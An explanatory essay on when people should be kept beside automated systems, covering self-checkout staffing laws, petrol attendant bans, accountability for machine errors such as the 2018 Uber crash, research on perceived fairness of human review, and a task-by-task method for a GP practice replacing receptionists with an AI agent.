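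Jumbo's success in spreading the idea shows that it is popular, or at least cheap and good for publicity, but not that it makes anyone less lonely. The scheme is also meant to help staff notice early signs of loneliness, which could matter more than the chat if the cashier knows whom to tell. Some shops also have a "chat corner", where local volunteers offer coffee and help with gardening or shopping. Finding a weekly visitor there helps a lonely person much more than a chat at the till.

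A chat checkout is inexpensive because the cashier is also processing purchases. Suppose she costs €20 an hour and normally serves 30 customers, or about 67 cents each. If she slows down and serves 15, each customer costs €1.33, so the conversation adds 67 cents. A shop that has already replaced its cashiers would have to pay the full €1.33.

There is some evidence that such small encounters do people good. In 2014 the psychologists Gillian Sandstrom and Elizabeth Dunn reported an experiment with 60 people on their way into a busy Starbucks. They asked half to smile at the barista and have a brief conversation, and the other half to be as efficient as possible. The people who chatted left in a better mood and with a stronger sense of belonging.

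Also in 2014, Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder asked some Chicago train commuters to talk to a stranger and others to sit alone. Those who talked had a more pleasant journey, although other commuters, asked to imagine the experiment, had predicted the opposite. Shoppers may likewise choose self-checkout because they wrongly expect small talk to be awkward. So the 54% share of transactions going through self-checkout doesn't prove that customers are happier there, especially in shops where most of the staffed checkouts are shut.

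The experiments measured people's mood just after a single conversation, in a group who had agreed to take part. Improving someone's mood at the counter is far from curing chronic loneliness, and a cashier ordered to chat may be worse company than one who feels like talking. Jumbo's chief commercial officer at the time, Colette Cloosterman-van Eerd, stressed that staff wanted to work on the chat checkouts. Their willingness is probably important, and it would be hard to require by law.

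### Counting cashiers and counting attendants

In June 2026, Rhode Island became the first American state to require shops to keep staff alongside self-checkout. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to all grocery shops with self-checkout. For every three machines in operation, a shop must run one ordinary checkout at which a person scans, bags and takes payment. At least one of these checkouts must meet Americans with Disabilities Act accessibility standards. Anyone monitoring the machines must have no other duties.

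Some Californian cities passed rules that sound the same but count different people. Long Beach's took effect in September 2025 and requires one employee to supervise every three machines. Costa Mesa and Santa Ana followed in 2026 with nearly identical rules, as Rosenquist and Stilley (2026), in *From Long Beach to Providence*, explain. Jackson Lewis' *City Of Costa Mesa To Require Staffing For Self-Check Out* (2026) sets out the terms there. In a large supermarket running twelve machines at midday, the difference would look like this:

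| | Rhode Island | Costa Mesa |
|---|---|---|
| Staffed checkouts | 4 | 1 |
| People supervising the machines | No minimum | 4 |
| Other work for those people | None | None that interferes with watching |
| Alcohol and tobacco at the machines | No rule | Banned |
| Food shops of 15,000 square feet or less | Covered | Exempt |

Costa Mesa's supervisors have a control role, and the city even requires that staff and local police be able to see the machines. Better machines would make most of that supervision unnecessary. Rhode Island's cashiers offer an alternative to the machines, and customers who can't or won't use a machine would still need cashiers however well the machines worked. The Rhode Island Act doesn't require anyone to watch the machines, and only restricts what else a person watching them may do at the same time.

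The Rhode Island ratio applies from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., except in emergencies or severe weather. A shop that breaks it first gets a written warning. After that, the fine for each day is four hours' pay at the top rate for a cashier, up to $500. At $20 an hour the fine is $80, while one more cashier for the full twelve hours would cost $240. A shop might therefore prefer to pay the fine, but after thirty days' notice its failure to comply falls under the state's law on deceptive trade practices, which is more serious.

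Both kinds of ratio depend on how many machines are running, so a shop can comply by switching some off. A Rhode Island supermarket with two cashiers and twelve machines could hire two more cashiers or run six machines. ABC7's *Self-checkout at some Long Beach stores closed due to new staffing ordinance* (2025) reported that four Vons supermarkets in Long Beach closed all their self-checkouts within days of the rule taking effect. Cashiers gained work if Vons then opened more staffed checkouts, but otherwise customers just waited longer.

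### Theft as the official reason

UFCW Local 324's *Long Beach Becomes First City in the Nation* (2025) presents the Long Beach rule as protection for workers and customers. The union campaigned for it under the name "Safe Stores are Staffed Stores". Before the council voted, the city manager looked into the claim that self-checkout was causing theft and straining the police. He told councillors in *Grocery Store and Drug Retail Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up* (Modica, 2025) that the city had no local data linking self-checkout to theft. Reported petty thefts were 11.1% lower in the early months of 2025 than a year before, though shoplifting had risen steeply in 2024 and some shops may have stopped reporting it.

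A year earlier, a similar bill requiring one employee for every two machines had failed in the Californian legislature. Its supporters had argued mainly that self-checkout reduced the need for front-line staff and undermined good work. In Long Beach the emphasis moved to crime. One reason was that a Californian city has to show that its rules for private businesses are reasonably connected to public health, safety or welfare. A council can more easily defend a rule aimed at preventing theft than one aimed at protecting cashiers' jobs.

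Crootof and colleagues warned about job-protection rules presented as safeguards, though the union may sincerely want both to protect jobs and to prevent theft. If theft is the official reason, a supermarket can respond with exit gates and on-screen prompts, and the cashiers' interests are no longer discussed.

Theft is also a poor reason to require shops to keep staff at checkouts. The shop bears most of the cost of stolen goods, so it already has an incentive to hire someone when that would save more than the wage. To justify a requirement, lawmakers would have to believe they understand the shop's losses better than its managers do. Payments Dive reports that the union behind Rhode Island's law cited the $244 million the state's retailers lost to theft in 2022. That figure covers theft in general and doesn't measure how much a staffed checkout would prevent.

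### Costs that fall on other people

The case for a law is stronger where understaffing harms someone other than the shop. Abuse is one example, because an attendant being shouted at every week affects the company's accounts only if she goes off sick or resigns. In Beck's survey, 47% of attendants with up to four machines felt able to cope, compared with 26% of those with nine or more. That supports some limit on how many machines one person must watch, but not a limit of three in particular, since 31% of attendants thought that five or six was manageable. A rule that the attendant has no other duties is easier to justify than a fixed ratio, because it adapts to how busy the shop is.

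Access for customers is a better example still. Rhode Island's sponsors said they were worried about frustrated shoppers, particularly older ones. Someone who can't read the screen or reach the scanner may spend too little to influence a supermarket's staffing, yet can be left unable to shop there when the last cashier goes. Even with a perfect machine, some of these people would need help with bags or coins, or want someone to handle a purchase they find confusing. An accessible staffed checkout therefore passes the perfect-machine test, which the ratio mostly fails. If one such checkout is enough for every customer who needs a person, any others are for convenience, which the shop has good reason to consider without being required to.

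One accessible checkout may not be enough for an older customer who can't stand for long if twenty people are queuing for it. A legislature could address this by requiring a priority queue or a maximum wait, but either would be harder to enforce than a ratio, which an official can check by counting. That simplicity is an advantage because inspection can be expensive. Long Beach's staff estimated that enforcing their city's rule by inspection could take three to five extra employees and up to $1 million.

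The remaining benefit of the extra cashiers goes to the cashiers themselves, so their jobs are partly warm-body roles that customers pay for. If an extra cashier costs $20 an hour and the shop serves 200 customers in that hour, each customer pays 10 cents, or somewhat less given the shopping she scans. With ten customers an hour, each would pay $2. Rhode Island has no exemption for small food shops, so a village shop like the one in Hummelsta could not legally open there by day without staff. Poor shoppers, who spend a larger share of their income on food, would also pay the higher prices, although poor people hold many of the jobs too.

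Voters might reasonably decide that keeping staff is worth 10 cents. Till jobs give some people a way into work, and having staff in the shops may make a high street more pleasant.

### Seventy-seven years of petrol attendants

The new laws are too recent for anyone to know how they affect prices, but petrol stations provide a much longer record. New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own tanks since 1949, and Oregon introduced the same ban in 1951. Elsewhere in the United States, self-service spread in the 1970s and 1980s, and attendants almost disappeared.

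New Jersey's statute lists fire, the fumes that drivers would breathe, and the difficulty some people have in using a pump as reasons for the ban. According to a popular account, Irving Reingold had opened a large self-service station in Hackensack and was selling petrol for a few cents less than his competitors, who persuaded the legislature to stop him in 1949. Drivers in the other states have now filled their own tanks for decades, and few people there regard it as dangerous. As pumps got safer, fire became a weaker reason for keeping an attendant, as tends to happen with control reasons.

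New Jersey kept the law, and in a 2022 Rutgers University poll 73% of residents said they would rather have someone pump their petrol than do it themselves. This is a stated preference, though it comes from people who have used the service all their lives. They don't see its price, however, because no station may offer them a cheaper pump without an attendant. In states where drivers had that choice, most took the discount.

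Economists who have studied the bans have mostly put their cost at a few cents a gallon. At four cents, filling a twelve-gallon tank costs 48 cents more, or about $25 a year for a driver who buys a tank every week. Whether that is a modest price or a considerable one depends on how much the driver minds getting out of the car, especially in the rain. For many years drivers in New Jersey had no reason to notice the extra cost, because the state's low petrol tax kept its prices below those of its neighbours.

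Oregon has moved towards letting drivers choose. It first relaxed its ban on self-service in rural counties, where a station might otherwise have had to close at night because it had no attendant. In 2023 it allowed self-service everywhere. Stations in the more populous counties must still staff at least half of their pumps and charge the same price at both kinds. Drivers there can therefore have an attendant without paying extra, and those who serve themselves help to pay for the service. This resembles Rhode Island's rule for supermarkets, but with a higher ratio of staffed to self-service.

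The Americans with Disabilities Act gives disabled drivers a right to help without a general ban on self-service. A self-service station has to fill the tank of a disabled driver who asks, at the self-service price. This rule doesn't apply when only one employee is working, which at many stations is most of the night. A driver who can't get out of the car then has to find another station or go home.

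Rhode Island's Act exempts shops from the "staffing ratio" after 8 p.m. but does not mention the accessible checkout separately. On a literal reading, that checkout should stay open for as long as the machines do. A supermarket could argue that it is part of the ratio and can therefore close at 8 p.m. The state's labour department has the power to write the detailed rules, and could settle the question before a wheelchair user needs the checkout later in the evening.

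## Can a member of staff answer for what a machine does?

When a self-service till charges someone twice, the customer usually complains to the attendant, who didn't write the software and may not know why it went wrong. Whether she can answer for the till depends on what answering involves. It includes at least four acts: explaining what happened, putting it right for the person it happened to, accepting a penalty, and changing the system so that it doesn't happen again. Three kinds of staff could typically do this much:

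| Act | Station attendant, after a train skips a stop | Care-home nurse, after a sensor misses a fall | Shop assistant, after a till charges twice | Only the operator or maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | Pass on what the control room says | Say what she saw and did | Go through the receipt | Find out why the system failed |
| Put right | Find the passenger another route | Treat the injury, check more often | Refund the money, if the shop lets her | Pay substantial compensation |
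| Accept a penalty | Lose her job | Lose her job and her licence | Lose her job | Pay fines and damages |
| Change the system | Report the fault | Report it, stop relying on that sensor | Report it, switch off the till | Alter the software, staffing or rules |

Staff on the spot are most useful for putting things right. A passenger stranded at the wrong station late at night wants a way home more than an explanation of the signalling software. Staff are least able to change the system. Accepting a penalty, unlike the other three acts, takes no power or knowledge, so an organisation can pass it on to its most junior employee.

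### The case for a human who answers

Nobody can punish a machine. The prospect of a fine or dismissal may make a company or a manager more careful, but software has no money or job to lose. So some person or organisation has to bear the consequences when a machine does harm, though it doesn't follow that this should be the person on the platform.

Some lawyers also think a fully automated decision on something important insults the dignity of the person it concerns, even if accurate, because the system deals with their "data shadow" and not with them. Crootof and colleagues describe a strong and a weak form of the claim that involving a human would help. In the strong form, a human's involvement makes the decision more respectful simply because she is human. In the weak form, it helps because of something she does, such as noticing circumstances the system ignored or giving the person affected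 a chance to object.

The two forms have different implications for a clerk who reads out a computer's refusal and can't change it. The strong form implies that the applicant is better off than if the refusal had come by email, while the weak form implies that the clerk has added nothing. Crootof and colleagues suggest that the weak form is easier to accept, and they are probably right, since an official who glances at a file for five seconds and stamps it shows little respect for anyone. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom they cite, calls the starker view of automation and dignity "neo-Luddite". But the weak form would no longer require a person if a machine could one day weigh individual circumstances and reconsider its decisions as well as a person can.

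### Do people think a decision is fairer with a human in it?

They generally do, and not only because a human might catch mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two imaginary hiring systems, eight times each. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and what an applicant could do about it. Each of these features made people more likely to choose a system:

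| Feature | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human decides after suggestions from AI, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants, then a human decides among the rest | 25.7 |
| A human will look again at a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
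| An independent body checks the system for bias | 6.8 |

Applicants valued involving a human about as much as removing two-thirds of the errors. The value they placed on an appeal hardly changed as wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than three points. This suggests that applicants didn't want an appeal only to correct mistakes, because they would then have valued it more when mistakes were more common.

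This comes fairly close to the perfect-machine test, though even the best system in the experiment wrongly rejected one good applicant in ten. There are other possible explanations. Applicants may have doubted that a company that made so many errors would handle appeals any better. The choices were also hypothetical, and the appeals took no time or effort.

One result suggests that people don't think very hard about what the human can do. Applicants preferred a human who decides after seeing the AI's suggestions to one who sees only the applicants the AI has let through, but by just three points. The gap didn't grow as errors rose, even though only the first human could accept someone the AI had wrongly rejected.

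Wang and colleagues discuss some earlier studies whose results are less favourable to human involvement. In one, rejected borrowers cared more about the type of review and its speed than about who carried it out. In another lending experiment, adding a human supervisor did not change how fair people thought the process was.

In court cases, people may be satisfied with very little human involvement. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 people evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants thought an algorithm was less fair than a human judge. The difference disappeared when a human considered the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the human's scrutiny was minimal. It disappeared completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among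 Black liberals, who may also have had less confidence in the human. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), an experiment with 264 people, also found that participants viewed joint decisions much like human ones.

How an organisation gets its information may matter more than whether a human is involved. *Governing algorithmic decisions* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) found that human oversight made public decisions by algorithm seem more legitimate. But according to Crootof and colleagues, it made far more difference whether the data had been collected for that decision or pooled by a third party.

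Seeming legitimate is useful because people are more likely to go along with a decision they accept. But a court could apparently get most of this benefit by paying a judge to skim each file. Token oversight may persuade people to accept a bad algorithm, a danger Chen and colleagues call "human-washing."

### The moral crumple zone

The person who makes a system look accountable may also take the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. While a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology, and the people who designed, bought and deployed it, "at the expense of the nearest human operator". A column in The Observer applies the term to people including the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the safety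 driver of an Uber test car.

In March 2018, an Uber car that was driving itself killed a woman walking across a road in Arizona. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) review the official findings in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber hadn't programmed it to recognise someone crossing there as a pedestrian, and for 4.1 seconds it classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before the impact. A car travelling at 40 miles an hour covers about 3.6 metres in that time.

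The driver bore some of the blame. She had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at her phone, and somebody watching the road might have braked. But Uber expected her to hold her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake for as long as the car drove itself, ready for an emergency that almost never came. Few people can stay alert like that. Investigators also criticised the company's safety culture.

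Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber reached a settlement with the victim's family, so Chiodo and colleagues go too far when they say that the law failed to hold the company accountable in any way. But the settlement was private, and the driver's name stayed in the news for years.

She had a control role. An attendant or carer who isn't there to correct the machine usually has even less power over it, so blaming them would be even less fair. People are still tempted to do so because staff are nearby and easy to identify. According to Crootof and colleagues, American judges regularly hold a human who was working with a robot liable for accidents involving it. Customers do something similar on a small scale when they shout at a shop assistant about a faulty till.

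### When nobody could have predicted the harm

Uber could have foreseen that people would walk across roads, but some philosophers are more worried about harm that nobody could have foreseen. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), began with the traditional view that a machine's maker or operator is responsible for what it does. But if the machine keeps learning, it may behave in ways that neither of them could predict, and Matthias thought it wrong to hold them responsible for that. Society would then have to give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine does harm and nobody is responsible. Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who objected to robot carers, takes a similar view. *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies* gives the example of a self-driving car that hits someone.

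Putting an employee beside the machine wouldn't close this gap. She usually can't predict what it will do as well as its maker can, so if unpredictability excuses the maker, it excuses her too.

A better reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing exactly what will go wrong. The owner of a dangerous dog doesn't know whom it will bite. Suppose a nursing home's residents have 60 falls a year and its sensors detect 95% of them. The manager can't say which falls the sensors will miss, but she should expect about three, and she can plan for them.

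The law can also make firms pay when nobody can identify an individual at fault. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure at its workplace. Parliament soon let mesothelioma victims claim the full amount from any one of those employers. Courts could divide the cost of an AI accident between the maker and the organisation using the system, even if no employee was present.

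This deals with compensation better than with moral responsibility. A large company may treat damages as a running cost, and a family who receives a cheque may still feel that nobody has owned up. Their complaint is reasonable, but the person who should own up is whoever chose the system or decided how many staff would work alongside it, even if that person wasn't in the building at the time.

### Looking as if a human decides

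Customers often can't tell whether the member of staff in front of them can influence an automated decision. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes a human's actual influence on a decision from the appearance of influence, and argues that people can be harmed whenever the two differ.

The term *skeuomorphic humanity* describes cases where a human seems to be involved but has no influence. It comes from "skeuomorph", a design feature that imitates an older object, such as the shutter click on a phone camera. Chatbots that pass for people are an example, but real people can be too. A clerk at an American motor vehicle office may refuse to register a car because the owner has her insurance card on her phone and not on paper. The owner argues with him because he looks like somebody who could make an exception. He can't, so she has wasted her time and may go home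 without finding out who could have helped.

The opposite is *faux automation*, in which a system looks automatic but depends on hidden human work. Amazon's checkout-free shops may have been an example. Another was Expensify, an app for expense claims. Its users thought software was reading their receipts until they learned in 2017 that people were transcribing some of them. The transcribers worked through an online platform where, by one estimate, average pay was about $2 an hour. The users had less privacy than they believed, and few could object to the workers' pay because they didn't know the workers existed.

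Faux automation also misdirects complaints. If a social network's users think that software deleted their posts, they will demand better software, when the problem may be that human moderators have too little time. The public then can't sensibly debate whether to automate the work, because it doesn't know how much is already automated.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues don't think it is always wrong to have a human who can't affect the decision. They mention an American family who were upset in 2019 when a doctor told a relative through a hospital robot's screen that he was dying. The news already came from a human, so the family missed having somebody in the room. A nurse sitting by the bed could have provided that without any power over the diagnosis. Her presence would be a form of care, and would mislead the family only if the hospital let them think that she could change the treatment.

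### A fall in the night

Crootof and colleagues say it may be legitimate to hold a human responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. For an employee, it makes sense to also require that she can stop the machine or report a fault without risking her job. Chiodo and colleagues include "lacking courage" among the reasons human oversight fails, and an employer can make courage much less necessary by giving her that protection.

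Suppose a nursing home has 30 residents on one floor. Two carers used to share the floor at night and look into every room each hour. The home then installed sensors that sound an alarm when somebody falls, reduced the night staff to one carer, and cut the rounds to one every three hours. Just after the 2 a.m. round, a woman slides slowly off her bed and breaks her hip. The sensor misses it. The carer spends much of the next three hours with a man who is ill, and finds the woman at 5 a.m.

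| Condition for fair blame | What the carer needed | What she had |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A warning that the sensor can miss slow falls | Training that presented the sensor as reliable |
| Time | Enough to check rooms between other tasks | 30 rooms to check at two minutes each, which takes an hour |
| Authority | The power to call in a second carer | A rule that only the manager could do so |
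| Protection | Safety in complaining about the staffing | A colleague who had complained and lost shifts |

She meets none of the conditions, so blaming her would be unfair. Continuing her hourly rounds would have filled her whole shift. The manager had the time and authority to decide differently about staffing. The maker may have had the best information, if its tests had shown that the sensor missed slow falls.

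Suppose instead that the manager had told the carer that the sensor in this room was unreliable and asked her to look in every half hour, which takes four minutes an hour. Suppose also that nobody was ill, that she could easily have called for help, and that she spent the night watching films. She would then deserve much of the blame, though the manager might still deserve some for relying on one person, who could have been busy. An inquiry that only asked who was on duty would blame the carer in both cases.

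Giving the carer more to do with the sensor wouldn't necessarily make responsibility clearer. Chiodo and colleagues argue that when a system consults a human repeatedly, people can follow its working more easily but find it harder to say whose contribution caused a harm. If the carer had adjusted the sensor's sensitivity five times that night to stop false alarms, the home would have a fuller record of events but more disagreement about who was responsible.

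Even when the carer isn't to blame, she can give part of the explanation. The woman's daughter will probably want to hear from the person who found her mother, and the carer can tell her when that was and what she did next. But the manager should be there too. Otherwise the carer will have to defend a staffing decision she didn't make, and the daughter will leave without learning whether the home plans to bring back the second carer.

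### A right to reach a human

Several laws give people a right to human involvement, but the human's powers vary a lot. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone credit. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to such decisions, and rights to human intervention and to contest the outcome. Official guidance, which Brennan-Marquez and colleagues quote, says that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture" and that the person overseeing the decision must have "the authority and competence to change the decision".

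A court can find that a machine in effect made a decision, even if a person formally had the final say. Chiodo and colleagues discuss a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that produces automated scores. Lenders made the final decision on each loan, but the EU's highest court held that producing the score could itself count as an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily.

Other laws require less. New York City makes employers who use certain hiring software tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but Wang and colleagues point out that the rules don't require employers to provide one. Crootof and colleagues mention a Connecticut law on "electronic self-help", which includes remotely disabling a product when the customer hasn't paid. Companies that do this must publish the name and number of a human who can process complaints.

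Spain's customer-service law of December 2025 covers more ordinary problems, such as a wrong electricity bill. It bars large companies and providers of essential services from relying on automated answering alone. A caller who asks for a person should normally reach one within three minutes. Companies have until the end of December 2026 to adapt.

The three-minute standard is useful because anyone can measure it, but reaching a person quickly does little good if she can only read out what is on her screen. She must be able to see what the system did and what information it used. She also needs the power to correct common errors herself and to pause the system's action while she looks into a complaint, so that the company doesn't cut off a customer's electricity before she has finished. For anything else, she needs to be able to pass the case to somebody with more authority and tell the customer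 when to expect an answer. A company that gives her none of this, and judges her by how quickly she ends each call, could meet the three-minute target without ever changing a decision.

None of these rights requires a member of staff to be there in person. Someone on the telephone can cancel a bill as well as someone at a counter, and can serve many more customers. A deaf customer may need text or video, and a confused one may need somebody to sit down with them and go through a letter. But most of the jobs created by a right to reach a human will be in call centres and offices.

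### How many jobs does a signature support?

Some researchers expect legal risk to protect much human work. In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) divided 923 occupations into 2,087 activities. Four language models scored each activity for how well AI could do it and how much damage a failure could cause. Risky work, such as high-stakes caretaking, was hard to automate. Gao and Huang suggest a "Compliance Premium" may emerge, in which workers' pay depends increasingly on their capacity to absorb risk.

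Much of this result is built into the scoring rule. If a failure could lead to severe litigation, the rule caps the activity's automation score at 0.3, and if a failure could injure or kill someone, the score is zero, however capable the AI is. Running a lift or a metro would score zero under this rule, yet operators automated both once they could show that the machines were safe enough, and they accepted liability for the accidents that still happened.

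Gao and Huang also asked 31 experts to score a sample of the activities. For the activities whose risk the language models disagreed about most, experts in law, ethics and management gave an average rating of 2.86 on a five-point scale, compared with the models' 2.51. People who have to think about liability may well be more cautious about AI, but a cautious company can buy insurance instead of employing somebody.

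The number of jobs also depends on how long the person who signs has to think. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day and staff work eight-hour shifts:

| What the human does | Time per case | Cases a day | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every decision at a glance | 30 seconds | 10,000 | About 10 |
| Reviews every decision properly | 20 minutes | 10,000 | About 417 |
| Reviews only the 2% that people challenge | 20 minutes | 200 | About 8 |

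Approving everything at a glance is human-washing, and it employs only ten people. Reviewing everything properly would employ hundreds, but most of them would be checking for errors, which is a control role, and the company would push to cut their numbers as errors became rarer. Handling challenges needs only eight people, though they may do more good than the ten who sign everything, because they spend their time on cases somebody cares about. Some of the work on challenges would also pass the perfect-machine test.

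Being responsible for a whole system takes fewer people still. England requires most care homes to have a registered manager, who answers to the regulator for how the home runs. A home with 60 residents needs no more registered managers than one with 20.

Accountability alone is therefore unlikely to keep many people beside machines, but it could make an existing job more useful. A shop that already has an attendant at the self-service tills could let her refund up to €20 without asking a manager, so a customer who has paid twice for a sandwich doesn't have to write to head office.

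## How should an AI deployment decide which people to keep?

Most jobs beside a machine mix several roles, so an organisation should decide what to keep task by task. A workable procedure is to record what staff do, sort each task by role, find out whether equipment or a remote person could meet the need, and work out who pays and who benefits. The organisation then tries working without the person before removing them permanently.

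Suppose a group of twelve British GP surgeries wants to replace its reception desks with an AI agent that answers the phone, books appointments, handles repeat prescriptions and checks patients in on screens by the door. Studies of real surgeries show what the group's managers might overlook.

### Recording what the desk does

*Impact of the clinically oriented roles of a general practice receptionist* (Ban, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 British studies and found that GP receptionists do a much more medical job than advertisements for it suggest. The advertisements still describe an office job for someone with "people skills", but receptionists judge who is most urgent when requests outnumber appointments. They also handle repeat prescriptions and tell patients their blood test results. Some doctors regard even the urgent bookings as non-clinical work, so a list of receptionists'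 tasks drawn up by doctors could easily miss the hardest part.

*Exploring the clinically orientated roles of the general practice receptionist* reports that receptionists also manage patients' emotions and use their own judgment when a prescription request doesn't match the file. *Evolution of the general practice receptionist role and online services* found that automation had created a new task, helping patients to use the online services. It also reports that the job differs between surgeries because tasks tend to go to whoever is good at them. A list made at one surgery therefore won't be accurate for the other eleven.

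The group could put an observer at each desk for two weeks, including the Monday morning rush. The observer would write down every request and anything receptionists do without being asked, such as noticing that a man in the waiting room has turned grey. Receptionists and patients would then correct the list. Staff have a reason to lengthen it and managers to shorten it, so the observer should preferably work for neither. Involving staff early also helps with the move to automation. Europe's Rail concluded that such moves depend heavily on whether the people who will use a system help to design it.

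### Sorting the tasks and finding the cheapest adequate help

The group's list might look like this once somebody has sorted it:

| Task at the desk | Role | What could meet the need |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a routine appointment | None, since this is the agent's own task | The agent |
| Checking who gets the last urgent appointment | Control | A nurse at another site |
| Spotting a prescription request that doesn't match the file | Control | Software that flags it, and a pharmacist by phone |
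| Calming someone who fears the agent has misunderstood | Reassurance | A named person by phone |
| Putting right a lost booking | Accountability | Anyone with the power to change the diary |
| Talking through a worrying test result | Care | A nurse, by phone or in person |
| Helping someone who can't use the screen | Care | Someone on the spot |
| Noticing that a waiting patient looks very ill | Care | Someone on the spot |

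*What Human Preference Means in Practice*, by the consultancy Korn Ferry, similarly divides jobs into responsibilities and scores each for how much it matters that a human does it. Within human resources, for example, payroll scores low and coaching scores high. Splitting jobs like this is sensible, but language models produce the scores and the firm's own experts check them, so the scores are no substitute for asking a surgery's patients.

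Sometimes people who complain about a machine only want a better machine. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, describes a public comment on customer service rules that New York City proposed in October 2026. The commenter had to yell at a pharmacy's AI phone system for more than four minutes just to leave a message about a prescription. They said a voicemail box would do, and didn't ask for a human.

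Other needs require a person, but that person can be far away. Kinch's *When Self-Service Backfires* reports an experiment with over 300 people who applied for loans online at an American credit union. One group heard nothing until the decision, another got text messages about their application's progress, and a third got the same messages with a loan officer's phone number and an invitation to call. The messages alone did no good, and may have made people more anxious by reminding them that somebody was judging them. With the phone number added, the share who took out their loan rose from 64% to 80%.

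In a later laboratory study of investing, few participants used a chat with an expert, but having the option made anxious people feel better about their decisions. The option helped only when the service caused the anxiety, not when a stressful film clip did. Patients waiting for a test result are anxious about what the agent is handling, so a phone number should help them too. But the participants knew the service only briefly, and patients who ring a number for years without ever getting through will stop finding it comforting.

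A human receptionist doesn't always reassure patients. In some of the studies Ban and colleagues reviewed, patients didn't want to tell receptionists their symptoms, and some believed that receptionists hid available appointments to protect the doctors. These patients may well prefer the AI agent.

### Who pays and who benefits

If a receptionist costs £18 an hour and deals with 30 patients in that time, she costs 60p per patient. Once the agent handles the routine requests, perhaps only three of the 30 still need her, and she costs £6 for each. NHS patients pay nothing at the desk, so the group would bear that cost.

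The group would also keep all the money saved by removing her, while other people bore some of the burden. If the agent takes two minutes longer per patient than she did, 30 patients spend an extra hour in total for every hour of wages the group saves. A patient who gives up on the agent and goes to a hospital emergency department costs the group nothing, but costs the NHS a good deal. Patients would also gain some benefits, such as being able to book at midnight after a late shift.

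The NHS funds both the surgeries and the hospitals, so it is in the best position to weigh their costs against each other. If removing receptionists sends more patients to hospital, the NHS could pay surgeries to keep someone at the desk and write this requirement into their contracts.

### Companies that removed people first

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents. Fortune (2025) reported that by May 2025 the company was recruiting again so that customers could always reach a human. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that Klarna had focused too much on cost and had ended up with "lower quality". But TechInformed reported that the new agents were being hired only as freelancers, that Klarna's total staff was still shrinking as people left, and that the AI would still handle customers' first contact.

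Other companies may do the same. Gartner (2026), a research and consulting firm, predicted in February that half the companies that had cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. Forrester, a competitor, estimated that 55% of employers regretted laying off workers for AI-related reasons, according to The Washington Times (2026). Both firms sell advice on the subject, and Gartner thinks the wider economy influenced most of the recent cuts. One Gartner analyst said AI "isn't mature enough" to replace human agents. Companies that rehire for that reason are filling control roles, and may cut those roles again as the AI improves.

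Over a year, the US Social Security Administration expanded its automated phone service from about 300,000 calls a month to almost 2.9 million. Some callers told KFF Health News that the bot gave canned replies unrelated to their questions. In July 2025 the agency began assigning about 1,000 local office employees a day to answer phones. The average time to answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 minutes in July, according to an audit by the agency's inspector general, *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025).

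More staff very probably helped. But on those days they weren't serving visitors at their own offices, and the auditors didn't examine what happened there. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026), a left-leaning think tank, points out that callers who are answered sooner don't necessarily get what they need.

### Removing the desk on trial

Klarna and the Social Security Administration changed everything at once, so neither can say exactly what the change did. Two hospitals in Melbourne were more careful about withdrawing weekend physiotherapy, social work and similar services, which they had been providing without good evidence that these helped. Haines, Bowles and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of disinvestment from weekend allied health services*, withdrew the services from twelve wards in random order, in stages a month apart. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, let them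 compare wards that had lost the services with wards that still had them in the same month.

The researchers required evidence that removal would not cause too much harm. They set limits in advance, such as a rise of two percentage points in the share of patients who had to return to hospital unexpectedly. Removal passed only if the whole 95% confidence interval lay below the limit. For example, it would have failed if the best estimate were a one-point rise, with an interval from a one-point fall to a three-point rise. Under this rule, a trial too small to detect harm can't be used as proof of safety. Patients who met criteria agreed beforehand could still get weekend treatment.

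After the weekend services stopped, patients stayed 1.3 days longer on average. The hospitals then brought back a redesigned service in stages, and patients stayed 1.6 days longer with it than without it. That stays were longer after both changes suggests that staff needed time to adjust to any change, or that other things were happening in the hospitals. If the researchers had studied only the withdrawal, they might have concluded that weekend services shorten stays.

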